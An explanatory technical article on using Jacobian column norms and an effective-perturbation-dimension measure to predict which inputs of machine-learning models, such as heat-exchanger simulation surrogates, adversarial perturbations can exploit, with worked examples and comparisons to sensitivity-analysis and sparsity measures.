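# Jacobian column norms and effective input dimension as predictors of where a learned model can be attacked

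## Perturbations, gradients and the Jacobian

A machine-learning model turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. An adversarial perturbation is a change to those inputs, usually small, chosen to make the output wrong. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input, measured at one input point. Where a rate is large, a small input change produces a large output change, so the Jacobian is a natural place to look for a model's weak points. The length of each column measures how strongly one input affects the whole output. The effective perturbation dimension is a single number that measures how much this influence is concentrated in a few inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) introduced this measure to explain attacks on neural networks that stand in for slow simulations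 of a heat exchanger.

### Adversarial perturbations

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and mentions attacks on linear spam filters from 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. They searched for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of altered photographs, the image-recognition network AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition of an adversarial example.

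Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes of the same size. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The difference came from the direction of the changes, which slopes give information about.

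### The attacker's budget

An attacker who may change any input by any amount can always fool the model, for example by replacing the whole image with another. Calling a model vulnerable is therefore of little use without a budget, which limits how much the attacker may change. Researchers usually state the budget as a limit on a norm, a measure of the size of the perturbation δ = (δ₁, ..., δ_d) over d inputs. Four norms are common, and two small perturbations of a three-input model show how they differ.

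| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | δ = (0.3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of inputs changed | 3 | 1 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.1 | 0.3 |

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) writes all four budgets in the same form: the chosen norm of δ must not exceed a limit ε, and every altered pixel must stay between 0 and 1. An L∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, while an L0 limit restricts how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

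A budget that limits the change to each input number can be converted into one that limits the L2 length of the whole perturbation, but the conversion loses a lot. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses colour images of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each number may change by up to 3/255, the perturbation can reach an L2 length of about 5. But an L2 budget of 5 would also let an attacker change 25 of those numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

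Some recent work combines limits for this reason. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits both the total L1 budget and the change to each coordinate. Lowering the per-coordinate cap restricts the attacker even when the total stays the same, and the paper does not treat capped and uncapped attackers as equally capable. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) gives each input its own permitted range and limits the average change per input to at most 4/255.

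The literature on sensitivity often considers two kinds of attack. A sparse attack may change at most k inputs, each within a stated range. A dense attack may change every input, within a limit on either the total change or the largest single change. Sparse attacks need the stated range because an attacker who could set even one temperature reading to a million degrees would have no real constraint. Roy and colleagues let the attacker replace up to k of 102 inputs, for k from 1 to 10, and keep each new value within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data.

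*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates attacks that look for the worst effect within a fixed perturbation budget from attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation. Column norms fit more easily with a fixed budget, since they measure how far the output moves for a given change of input.

### What counts as a successful attack

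A classifier returns a label, such as the name of an animal. An attack succeeds when it changes that label. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) describes this as pushing the input across the nearest decision boundary, the border between the regions of two labels. The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs whose labels the attacker changes.

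A low attack success rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *RobustBlack* (2024) explains that computing the exact share of inputs on which a classifier withstands every permitted perturbation is generally intractable, and is NP-hard even for single-layer networks when perturbations are bounded by a norm. A real attack gives only an upper bound on that share, because a better attack may succeed on inputs where it failed.

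A regression model outputs continuous numbers rather than labels, so an attack's effect can be measured by how much the error grows. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an undefended model trained on the Wine data set had a root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error size) of 0.75 on clean inputs and over 15 under attack. To turn such figures into a success rate, the experimenter has to choose a threshold for what counts as a successful attack.

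Roy and colleagues measure attack success on surrogates, models that reproduce the output of a slower physical simulation. They divide the length of the output change by the length of the clean output and count the attack as successful when the ratio exceeds 30%. Both lengths come from the surrogate, so the ratio does not measure error against the true flow at the altered inputs. The success rate depends strongly on the threshold. With one input changed, every attack on the surrogate S-DeepONet passed a 10% threshold, 17.1% of attacks passed 30%, and none passed 40%. A success rate for a regression model therefore needs to be reported with both the attack budget and the threshold.

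### The Jacobian and the first-order approximation

Let f be a model with d inputs and m outputs. Its Jacobian J at an input point x is an m × d matrix. The entry in row j and column i is the partial derivative ∂f_j/∂x_i, the rate at which output j changes as input i changes and the other inputs stay fixed. If the model has a single output, the Jacobian has one row, which is the gradient.

The matrix gives a forecast of what a small perturbation will do:

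f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

For each output, the formula multiplies each input's change by the output's slope with respect to that input, then adds up the results. A model with three inputs and two outputs is enough to show how this works.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Column norm | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The column norm is the Euclidean length of a column. For input 1 it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If input 1 increases by 0.1, the predicted change in output is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The same increase in input 2 alone gives (0, 0.1), and in input 3 alone (0.1, 0), each of length 0.1. So when only one input changes, the predicted change in output has a length equal to that input's column norm times the size of the step.

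Raising all three inputs by 0.1 together changes the forecast by (0.4, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.64. This is less than 0.7, the sum of the lengths of the three separate changes, because those changes do not all point in the same direction. In this example, an attacker who can move only one input by 0.1 does best to choose input 1, which has the largest column norm. That changes the forecast by 0.5, or 78% of the effect of moving all three.

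The Jacobian predicts changes in the output only approximately, because slopes change as the input moves. The gap between the predicted and true change is the linearisation error. For example, the model f(x) = x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1. For a step of 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.2 and the true rise is 0.21, an error of 0.01. For a step of 1, the predicted rise is 2 and the true rise is 3, an error of 1. For smooth models, the error shrinks faster than the step, but this helps only if the attacker is limited to small perturbations.

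In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that real networks are close enough to linear, over the distances that attackers use, for linearity itself to make them vulnerable. Consider an output that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε raises the output by εmn by increasing the inputs with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. This effect grows in proportion to n, even though no single input moves by more than ε. With 1,000 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and steps of 0.01, the output moves by 1. If the signs of the steps were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the output would typically move by about 0.03. This cancellation also explains why random noise has little effect on MNIST.

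*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, and within one piece the first-order forecast is exact. The paper counted the linear pieces along straight lines from images to their adversarial versions. It found many, and they were packed more densely along adversarial directions than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out the strict version, in which one linear piece covers the whole path. A looser version is still consistent with the result, since slopes can change from piece to piece and still add up to movement in roughly the forecast direction. If this version were false, the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues built on the linear forecast would hardly have worked as often as it did.

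The forecast also shows how the choice of norm affects which inputs an attacker should change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the best first-order attack for each norm from Hölder's inequality. Output 1 of the example has slopes 3, 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.1 under an L∞ limit, the best attack raises inputs 1 and 3 by 0.1 each, for a predicted rise of 0.4 in the output. Under an L2 limit, it raises them in the ratio 3 to 1, for a rise of about 0.32. Under an L1 limit, it raises only input 1, for a rise of 0.3.

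### How attackers search

In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and can therefore calculate gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, the simplest white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the model's loss (the penalty minimized in training) with respect to the inputs, then moves each input by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With ε = 0.25, it raised a shallow classifier's error rate on MNIST to 99.9%.

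Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and projecting the perturbation back into the budget if it exceeds the limit. The L∞ version of the attack in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* reduces to the fast gradient sign method with a single full-size step. Because PGD recomputes the gradient, it depends less on one linear approximation being accurate over the whole distance.

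Gradient-free evolutionary search needs only black-box access. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by querying the model, and forms new candidates from the better ones. Roy and colleagues used one such method, differential evolution, to choose both the inputs to alter and their new values in about two minutes per attack. The search doesn't use the Jacobian, so if it still selects the inputs with the largest column norms, that is better evidence that the norms predict where a model can be attacked than the success of a gradient-based attack would be.

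Some early results connect the size of the Jacobian with the success of attacks. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) investigated why attack success rates differed widely between models with almost the same training settings. It trained small MNIST networks towards several fixed Jacobian sizes, with eight networks per size, and found that an iterated gradient attack succeeded more often as the Jacobian grew. The study of Jacobian regularization also found that training on adversarial examples lowers the average size of the Jacobian at perturbed inputs, even though this training doesn't penalise the Jacobian directly.

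Those findings concern the overall steepness of networks on a narrow set of image tasks. They don't show which inputs matter, which is what someone with 102 sensor readings to protect and money to harden three of them needs to know. Gradient masking is a further problem, because a model's gradients can be too small or erratic to guide an attack even though successful perturbations exist. Can a defender use derivatives at a point to identify the inputs an attacker will exploit?

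## The column norm as a measure of one input's influence

To first order, an attacker with an L1 budget of ε changes the output most by using the whole budget on the input with the largest column norm.

### The worst case under an L1 budget

The predicted change Jδ is a sum of the Jacobian's columns, each multiplied by the change in its input. If s_i is the norm of column i, then

‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ |δ₁|s₁ + ... + |δ_d|s_d ≤ ε · max s_i

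The left-hand inequality holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The right-hand one holds because no column norm exceeds the largest and the sizes of the changes add up to at most ε. Spending the whole budget on the input with the largest column norm makes both equalities, so no L1 attack with the same budget can do better on the linear forecast.

The operator norm from L1 to L2 is the greatest output length per unit of L1 input change. Lewis (2023) proves in *A top nine list* that it equals the largest column norm. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) generalizes this result to any Lp norm on the output, provided the same norm is used for the columns.

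In the earlier example with column norms of 5, 1 and 1, the predicted change has length 0.5 if the whole L1 budget of 0.1 goes to input 1, and 0.29 if the budget is split equally between inputs 1 and 2.

The worst L1 attack therefore changes only the input with the largest column norm, which is why column norms suit attackers who can change only a few inputs. A sparse attacker who may change one input, with the same range for each, chooses the same input. An attacker who may change k inputs, where k is two or more, can use the full range on each, so the effect also depends on the directions of the columns. The range multiplied by the sum of the k largest column norms is still an upper limit on the effect, but it may not be reachable.

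For an L2 budget, the worst case is the Jacobian's largest singular value. For an L∞ budget, Lewis's formula takes the maximum over every pattern of plus and minus signs on the inputs. With 102 inputs there are about 5 × 10³⁰ such patterns, whereas finding the largest column norm only requires comparing 102 numbers.

### Computing the norms

The simplest way to estimate a column of the Jacobian is to change one input by a small step, rerun the model and divide the change in output by the step. Doing this for all d inputs takes d + 1 runs and requires no access to the model's internals. But a large step adds error from the model's curvature, and a very small one magnifies rounding error.

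Automatic differentiation needs no step size because it applies the chain rule to each operation in the model. Forward mode carries rates of change from the inputs to the outputs. If input i starts with a rate of 1 and the others with 0, the output rates are column i of the Jacobian. A full profile of column norms takes one pass per input, and the program can discard each column after computing its norm. Reverse mode works back from one output to all the inputs, so each pass gives one row.

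Software that offers only reverse-mode differentiation can still produce columns, using a method in *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020). One backward pass computes Jᵀu, where u is a placeholder vector. Since Jᵀu is linear in u, a second backward pass that differentiates it with respect to u gives Jv for any chosen v. Setting v to 1 at input i and 0 elsewhere gives column i.

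Random projections are cheaper when a model has many inputs and many outputs. The method draws a vector v with one standard normal number per output, forms the weighted sum of the outputs, and runs a single backward pass. This gives Jᵀv, whose entry i is the dot product of v with column i. That entry has mean 0 and variance s_i², so

s_i² = average of (Jᵀv)_i² over random v

A single pass gives a rough estimate for every input at once, and averaging over more draws improves it. The random vector has to be on the output side, because a random input vector changes all the inputs together. The length of the response can then be used to estimate the total of the squared column norms, but not each input's share. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives estimators of this total that use random vectors on either side.

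The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance s_i² has a standard deviation of √2 · s_i², so after K draws the standard error of the estimated s_i² is √(2/K) times the true value. With 30 draws this is about 26%, or roughly 13% for s_i itself. The percentage is the same for long and short columns.

Errors of this size can reverse the order of two inputs whose column norms are close. If the columns are perpendicular and one is 10% longer, estimates from 30 draws will be in the wrong order about 30% of the time. If one is 41% longer, so that its squared norm is double, this happens about 3% of the time. Noise also makes equal column norms look unequal. Among 102 mutually perpendicular columns of equal length, the largest estimate will typically be about 30% too high.

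Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, used a single projection to estimate the sum of all the squared column norms, which they added to the training loss to make classifiers less sensitive. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without this term. The estimation errors partly cancel over a batch of 100 images, and the resulting MNIST models were almost identical to those trained with the exact sum. Ranking the inputs at one point involves no batch, so the errors can't cancel in this way.

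Which method takes the least compute depends on the number of inputs and outputs. The surrogates that Roy and colleagues attacked turn 102 inputs into 15,908 outputs, namely pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points in the fluid. The table compares them with two image classifiers.

| Model | Forward passes for exact norms | Backward passes for exact norms | Backward passes for a 26% error in s_i² |
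|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-exchanger surrogate | 102 | 15,908 | 30 |
| MNIST classifier, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes | 784 | 10 | 30 |
| ImageNet classifier, 224 × 224 colour pixels, 1,000 classes | 150,528 | 1,000 | 30 |

Projections save the most on the ImageNet classifier. On MNIST there is no reason to use them, since ten backward passes give the exact answer. For the surrogates, 30 projections save about two thirds of the passes, but reducing the error in s_i² to 10% would take 200, nearly twice as many as the exact calculation. Passes in the two directions don't take exactly the same amount of compute, so these counts are only a guide. Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, develops more efficient estimators for the row norms of a matrix that can only be multiplied by vectors. These apply here because the row norms of Jᵀ are the column norms of J.

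### Units, resolution and the choice of output

Even an exact column norm depends on how the analyst represents the inputs and outputs. For example, a model might take a temperature in kelvin and a speed in metres per second, with both column norms equal to 1. The effective perturbation dimension, d_eff, is the square of the sum of the column norms divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 2²/2 = 2. If the analyst instead measures temperature in units of 17 K, a one-unit change is 17 times as large, so the norm of the temperature column rises to 17. d_eff then falls to 18²/290, or about 1.12, although the model still computes the same thing.

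The factor of 17 is realistic, since the inlet temperature in Roy and colleagues' training data has a standard deviation of 17.033 K. The standard deviation is 0.2615 m/s for the inlet speed and 6,303 W/m² for the heat flux at the wall. Dividing each input by its standard deviation, a common step before training, multiplies each kind of column by the corresponding standard deviation. The ranking of inputs by column norm can therefore be completely different in physical and standardised units.

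The column norm also depends on the output units. Pressure in the same data spans 3,930 pascals, while the most variable velocity component spans about 7 m/s. Without rescaling, a change across the whole pressure range would count about 550 times as much as one across that velocity range, so the column norm would measure almost only the effect on pressure. Roy and colleagues rescale each of the four fields to the range −1 to 1.

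Resolution causes a similar problem when an input is a curve. The surrogates receive the heat flux along a wall as 100 readings. Sampling the curve at 200 points instead halves the length of wall that each reading represents. In the simple case where the output depends on the total heat entering through the wall, this also halves each reading's column norm. If all 102 inputs had a norm of 1 before, d_eff rises from 102 to about 200. The inlet speed and temperature are now twice as influential as any heat-flux reading, though the physical system hasn't changed.

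Whether the halving is misleading depends on what the attacker controls. If the extra readings come from extra sensors, an attacker who controls one sensor does have less influence. But if software interpolates all 200 readings from a handful of sensors, corrupting one sensor moves many readings together. The analyst should then add the affected columns, each weighted by how far its reading moves, and take the length of the sum.

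The column norms also depend on the output mesh. If every part of the fluid gets twice as many output points, all the column norms grow by about √2 and their ranking stays the same. If the mesh is denser in some places, changes there count for more. Weighting each output by the volume of fluid around it would correct for this. Roy and colleagues used an unstructured mesh and left tests at other resolutions to future work.

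With a classifier, the analyst also has to choose which quantity to differentiate. The network computes raw scores called logits, softmax turns them into probabilities, and the training loss compares the probabilities with the correct label. Each stage has its own Jacobian. Suppose a classifier has two classes and equal logits. A unit increase in input 1 raises both logits by 3, while a unit increase in input 2 raises the correct class's logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1.

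| Quantity differentiated | Column norm, input 1 | Column norm, input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both logits | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Both probabilities | 0 | 0.71 |
| Loss | 0 | 1 |
| Difference between the logits | 0 | 2 |

The model is three times as sensitive to input 1 as to input 2 when the column norm is measured on the logits, but input 1 can never change the label because it moves both scores equally. Measuring the norm on the probabilities avoids this mistake, but the norm becomes very small when the model is confident. When the correct class has a probability of 99%, the norm for input 2 falls from 0.71 to 0.03 in the probabilities but stays at 1.41 in the logits. For an attack that aims to change a label, the difference between the two competing logits is usually the better output to measure.

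Hoffman and colleagues use logits for their penalty. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared penalties on logits and on probabilities, using 2,000 MNIST training images, and found that logits gave somewhat better accuracy after training. That result doesn't settle which Jacobian best predicts where a model can be attacked.

The loss gradient can also mislead in regression. If y is the correct output, the gradient of the squared error is 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y), which is zero wherever the model's prediction is exactly right, even if the columns of J are long. A defender who looked only at this gradient would conclude that the model is least sensitive at those points.

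### Weighting by the allowed displacement

An analyst can remove the dependence on input units by multiplying each column norm s_i by Δ_i, the largest change the attacker may make to input i. The product s_iΔ_i is the predicted output change when the attacker moves that input by Δ_i. Measuring temperature in units of 17 K instead of 1 K multiplies the column norm by 17 and divides Δ_i by 17, so the product stays the same.

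This weighting can change the ranking. Suppose the three inputs with column norms 5, 1 and 1 have allowed displacements of 0.1, 1 and 0.2. The products are 0.5, 1 and 0.2, so the attacker gains most by changing input 2, even though input 1 has the largest column norm. If the attacker can change only one input, the largest s_iΔ_i is the exact first-order worst case.

How far an attacker can move a reading may also depend on its current value. Roy and colleagues keep altered readings within one standard deviation of the training mean, so a reading at the mean can move by at most one standard deviation. A heat flux of zero lies two standard deviations below the mean, so the attacker can move it by three. The heating profile in their data is half a sine wave, with values near zero at both ends of the wall. Readings there can move about three times as far as a reading at the mean, which a ranking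 by s_i alone does not account for. The linear forecast is also less reliable for such long moves.

Weighting requires the analyst to specify what the attacker can do, but it leaves open the choice of output and resolution. The analyst can then compute d_eff from the products s_iΔ_i instead of the column norms. In the temperature and speed example, if the attacker can change temperature by 17 K and speed by 1 m/s, d_eff is 1.12 in either set of units.

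### Local profiles and averages over data

Column norms describe the model at one input point and can differ at another. Averages over many points are easier to report but can hide these differences. Suppose input 1 has a norm of 1 and input 2 a norm of 0 at half the points, and the reverse is true at the rest. The averages then make the two inputs look equally sensitive, although only one is sensitive at each point.

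Engineers distinguish local from global sensitivity analysis for this reason. Global analysis considers inputs over their whole permitted range, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) explains. Morris screening, a widely used global method, picks a random starting point, moves each input in turn by a fixed and fairly large step, and divides each output change by the step to get an "elementary effect". With d inputs, repeating this from R starting points takes R(d + 1) model runs, so 20 starting points and 102 inputs need 2,060. The mean absolute effect estimates an input's overall influence. A large standard deviation means the effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs, but the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

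Morris screening has the same problem with units as column norms do. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) advises normalising the effects before ranking inputs measured in different units. The large step is useful for studying attacks because, if it equals the attacker's displacement, the elementary effect includes the curvature that a derivative leaves out.

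Derivative-based global sensitivity measures average true derivatives over the input distribution. The most common is ν_i, the mean of the squared derivative with respect to input i. For a model with many outputs, summing ν_i over the outputs gives the mean of s_i², so the mean squared column norm belongs to the same family. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) extends the theory to models with several outputs.

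These measures are popular partly because they put a limit on the total Sobol index, which is more expensive to compute. The total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that involves input i, alone or in combination with other inputs. If the inputs vary independently and the output has variance V, then

total Sobol index of input i ≤ C_i ν_i / V

The constant C_i depends on the distribution of input i. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) gives it as (b − a)²/π² for a uniform distribution from a to b, and as the variance σ_i² for a normal distribution. C_i scales with the square of the input's units, so it cancels the effect of a change of units.

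Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, derive the inequality by first isolating the part of the output that depends on input i, which averages to zero along that input. The Poincaré inequality says that the variance of such a function is at most C_i times its mean squared slope. Applying this bound along input i with the other inputs fixed, then averaging over those inputs, gives the result.

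The bound works well for finding inputs that contribute little variance but is less useful for measuring the important ones. In an eight-input test function from Kucherenko and Iooss, the most important input has a total Sobol index of 0.788 and a bound of 3.828, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. The least important inputs have an index of 0.000105 and a bound of 0.00051. The bounds rank the inputs correctly in this example, but Kucherenko and Iooss warn that rankings by bound and by index can be very different for highly nonlinear models. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) tightens the bounds by giving some parts of an input's range more weight than others.

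The mean squared derivative and the Sobol index can rank inputs differently. Suppose two inputs vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and the output is x₁ + 0.05 sin(40πx₂). Input 2 has a mean squared derivative of about 20, against 1 for input 1, but accounts for only 1.5% of the output's variance. An attacker limited to a step of 0.025 can change the output by up to 0.1 through input 2, but by only 0.025 through input 1. With the full range available, the attacker can change the output by up to 1 through input 1, but by no more than 0.1 through input 2. The derivative therefore gives the right ranking for the small budget, and the Sobol index gives the right one for the large budget. A Morris step of 0.05 would show no effect from input 2, because it spans exactly one period of the sine wave.

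These measures also differ from attacks because they assume independent inputs. In Roy and colleagues' data, a single number sets the height of the whole heat-flux curve, so all 100 readings rise and fall together. A sparse attacker, however, can change one reading without changing the other 99. The Jacobian covers this case because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one input while the rest stay fixed.

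Even an exact average of derivatives can miss a weakness. Roustant and colleagues describe an input that takes values between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, but never between 1 and 2. Suppose a model outputs 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, and rises smoothly in between. Its slope is zero at every data point, so its mean squared derivative is zero, but an attacker can change the output from 0 to 1 by moving the input from the lower interval to the upper one. No finite constant C_i exists for such a distribution.

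Rare sensitive points can make average column norms misleading even without a gap. Suppose input A has a column norm of 100 at one point in a thousand and 0.1 everywhere else, while input B has a norm of 4 everywhere. Input A's mean norm is 0.2 and its mean squared norm is about 10, compared with 4 and 16 for input B. Both averages rank B first, but an attacker who can wait for one of A's sensitive points can change the output about 25 times as much with a small perturbation to A as with an equal one to B.

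An analyst who samples 50 input points at random has a 95% chance of missing all the rare ones, and input A would then appear to have a norm of 0.1. Reporting the largest norm in the sample alongside the mean wouldn't help in that case. The analyst would need to sample about 3,000 points for a 95% chance of including even one rare point. A defender may therefore do better to search directly for the points where a column norm is largest.

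## Effective perturbation dimension as a measure of concentration

A search for sensitive points produces a separate list of column norms at each point, and for the heat-exchanger surrogates each list has 102 entries. The effective perturbation dimension, as Roy and colleagues defined it in March 2026, reduces each list to one number:

d_eff = (s₁ + ... + s_d)² / (s₁² + ... + s_d²)

In their examples with 100 inputs, d_eff is 1 if only one has a nonzero norm, 2 if two have the same norm and the rest have 0, and 100 if all the norms are equal. Uneven profiles give values in between, which needn't be whole numbers. The norms 5, 1 and 1 from the earlier example give 7²/27, or about 1.8.

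Doubling every column norm multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so d_eff stays the same. It carries no information about how sensitive the model is overall, only about how evenly the inputs share that sensitivity. An equivalent formula makes this plainer:

d_eff = d / (1 + CV²)

Here CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the column norms divided by their mean. The formula also implies that estimation noise has a fairly small effect on d_eff. With thirty random projections, each estimated norm has an error of about 13%. That can scramble the ranking of columns by norm, but for 102 perpendicular columns of equal length it lowers d_eff only from 102 to about 100.

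Roy and colleagues compute d_eff at each of 50 test points and then average the results. Averaging the profiles before computing d_eff can give a different result. In the earlier example of two inputs that are each sensitive at half the points, d_eff is 1 at every point, but the average profile has a d_eff of 2.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, April 2026), describes d_eff as a measure of how fast the Jacobian's singular values decay. That would be a different quantity, because each singular value belongs to a direction that can mix many inputs. Two inputs with identical columns have a d_eff of 2 under the original formula, but their Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value. The follow-up quotes the original measurements, so this is probably a loose description rather than a new definition.

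### Older uses of the formula

Roy and colleagues accurately describe d_eff as the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. Dividing each column norm by the total gives shares p₁, ..., p_d that add up to 1, and d_eff is then 1/(p₁² + ... + p_d²). Economists apply the same formula to market shares and read the result as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms. Three firms with 40%, 40% and 20% of a market are equivalent to 2.8 equal-sized firms. If the two larger ones merge, the number falls to 1.5.

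The formula is the same as Leslie Kish's effective sample size in survey statistics, with respondents' weights in place of column norms. If 50 respondents have a weight of 3 and another 50 have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 200²/500 = 80. When the responses are independent and equally variable, this means the weighted average is exactly as precise as an unweighted average over 80 people. The definition of d_eff doesn't give it a similar meaning for attacks.

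Physicists use a closely related measure, the participation ratio, to measure how many atoms take part in a vibration. *Localization of vibrational modes in high-entropy oxides* (2023) sums each atom's squared displacements over all directions, uses these sums in the formula in place of the column norms, and divides the result by the number of atoms. It counts a vibration as localised when the ratio is below 0.05, which means fewer than about 205 atoms in a simulated crystal of 4,096. If atoms correspond to inputs and directions of movement to outputs, the equivalent for a Jacobian uses the squared column norms, s_i², instead of s_i. Squaring gives large entries more weight, so the norms 5, 1 and 1 yield 1.2 instead of 1.8.

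The closest match is the "numerical sparsity" that Lopes (2012) defined for signals in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from few measurements, and the number needed depends on how many of the signal's entries are nonzero. Real signals rarely have entries of exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones is useless. Lopes instead used the square of the sum of the absolute entries, divided by the sum of their squares, which is d_eff applied to a signal. He proved that this never exceeds the number of nonzero entries, and equals it only when those entries all have the same absolute value.

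Lopes also gives a rule of thumb: a signal with k large entries and many small ones has a numerical sparsity of about k. This holds only if the small entries are small in total, and a hundred of them can add up to more than one large entry. Counting their total makes sense in compressed sensing, because the reconstruction error depends on the sum of the entries that an approximation leaves out. Lopes shows that the number of entries kept must grow at least in proportion to the numerical sparsity to keep this error small. The sum of the remaining entries doesn't matter to an attacker who changes only three inputs.

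Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, rescaled the same ratio to run from 0, when all entries are equal, to 1, when only one is nonzero. In terms of d_eff, his measure is

(√d − √d_eff) / (√d − 1)

A profile of 102 inputs with a d_eff of 32 scores 0.49.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, four of which come from the study of wealth inequality. Only the Gini index met all six. *DeepHoyer* (2019) notes that Hoyer's measure meets five. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) identifies the one it fails as "cloning", the requirement that joining a list to a copy of itself leave its sparsity unchanged, and considers this property inessential.

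By these criteria d_eff does slightly worse, because it also fails the "babies" test, which requires that adding zeros make a list sparser. Both failures suit the study of attacks. Cloning every input doubles d_eff, and an attacker who may change k inputs then controls a smaller share of the sensitivity. Adding 100 unused sensors makes no attack easier and leaves d_eff at 32, whereas Hoyer's measure would rise from 0.49 to 0.65. Dividing d_eff by the number of inputs, as physicists do with the participation ratio, satisfies all six criteria, but the result then depends on unused inputs, like Hoyer's measure.

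### A lower bound for attacks on one input

The sparse attack ratio ρ(k) is the length of the k largest column norms, taken as a vector, divided by the length of the whole profile, ‖s‖₂. For one input it is s_max/‖s‖₂, where s_max is the largest column norm. Roy and colleagues connect it with d_eff by proving that

ρ(1) ≥ 1/√d_eff

The proof is short. No column norm exceeds s_max, so s_max · s_i ≥ s_i² for every input i. Adding this up over all the inputs gives

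s_max (s₁ + ... + s_d) ≥ s₁² + ... + s_d²

Dividing both sides of s_max Σᵢ sᵢ ≥ ‖s‖₂² by ‖s‖₂ Σᵢ sᵢ gives s_max/‖s‖₂ ≥ ‖s‖₂/Σᵢ sᵢ = 1/√d_eff. The two sides are equal only if every column norm sᵢ is either s_max or 0.

A low d_eff therefore guarantees that one input stands out. If d_eff is 2, the largest norm is at least 71% of the length of the profile. An input can still stand out when d_eff is high, because the result gives only a lower bound on the largest norm.

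If one of a model's 102 inputs has a norm of 1 and the other 101 each have a norm of 0.054, the norms add up to 6.45 and their squares to 1.29, so d_eff is about 32. The bound gives ρ(1) ≥ 0.18, but the true value is 0.88. A model with 32 equally sensitive inputs and 70 insensitive ones has the same d_eff, but its ρ(1) is 0.18. Roy and colleagues' claim that d_eff "directly indicates how many input coordinates an adversary must perturb" for substantial damage is fair for the second model, but not for the first, where one input dominates.

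The table shows the range of ρ(1) that each value of d_eff allows when there are 102 inputs. ρ(1) is smallest when d_eff inputs have equal norms and the rest have zero norm, and largest when one input has a larger norm than the other 101, which all have equal norms.

| d_eff | Smallest possible ρ(1) | Largest possible ρ(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
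| 60 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 102 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only a d_eff close to the number of inputs rules out a dominant input. The problem gets worse with more inputs, because a larger number of tiny norms can add up to the same total. In an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, d_eff can be 32 even when ρ(1) is 0.9999.

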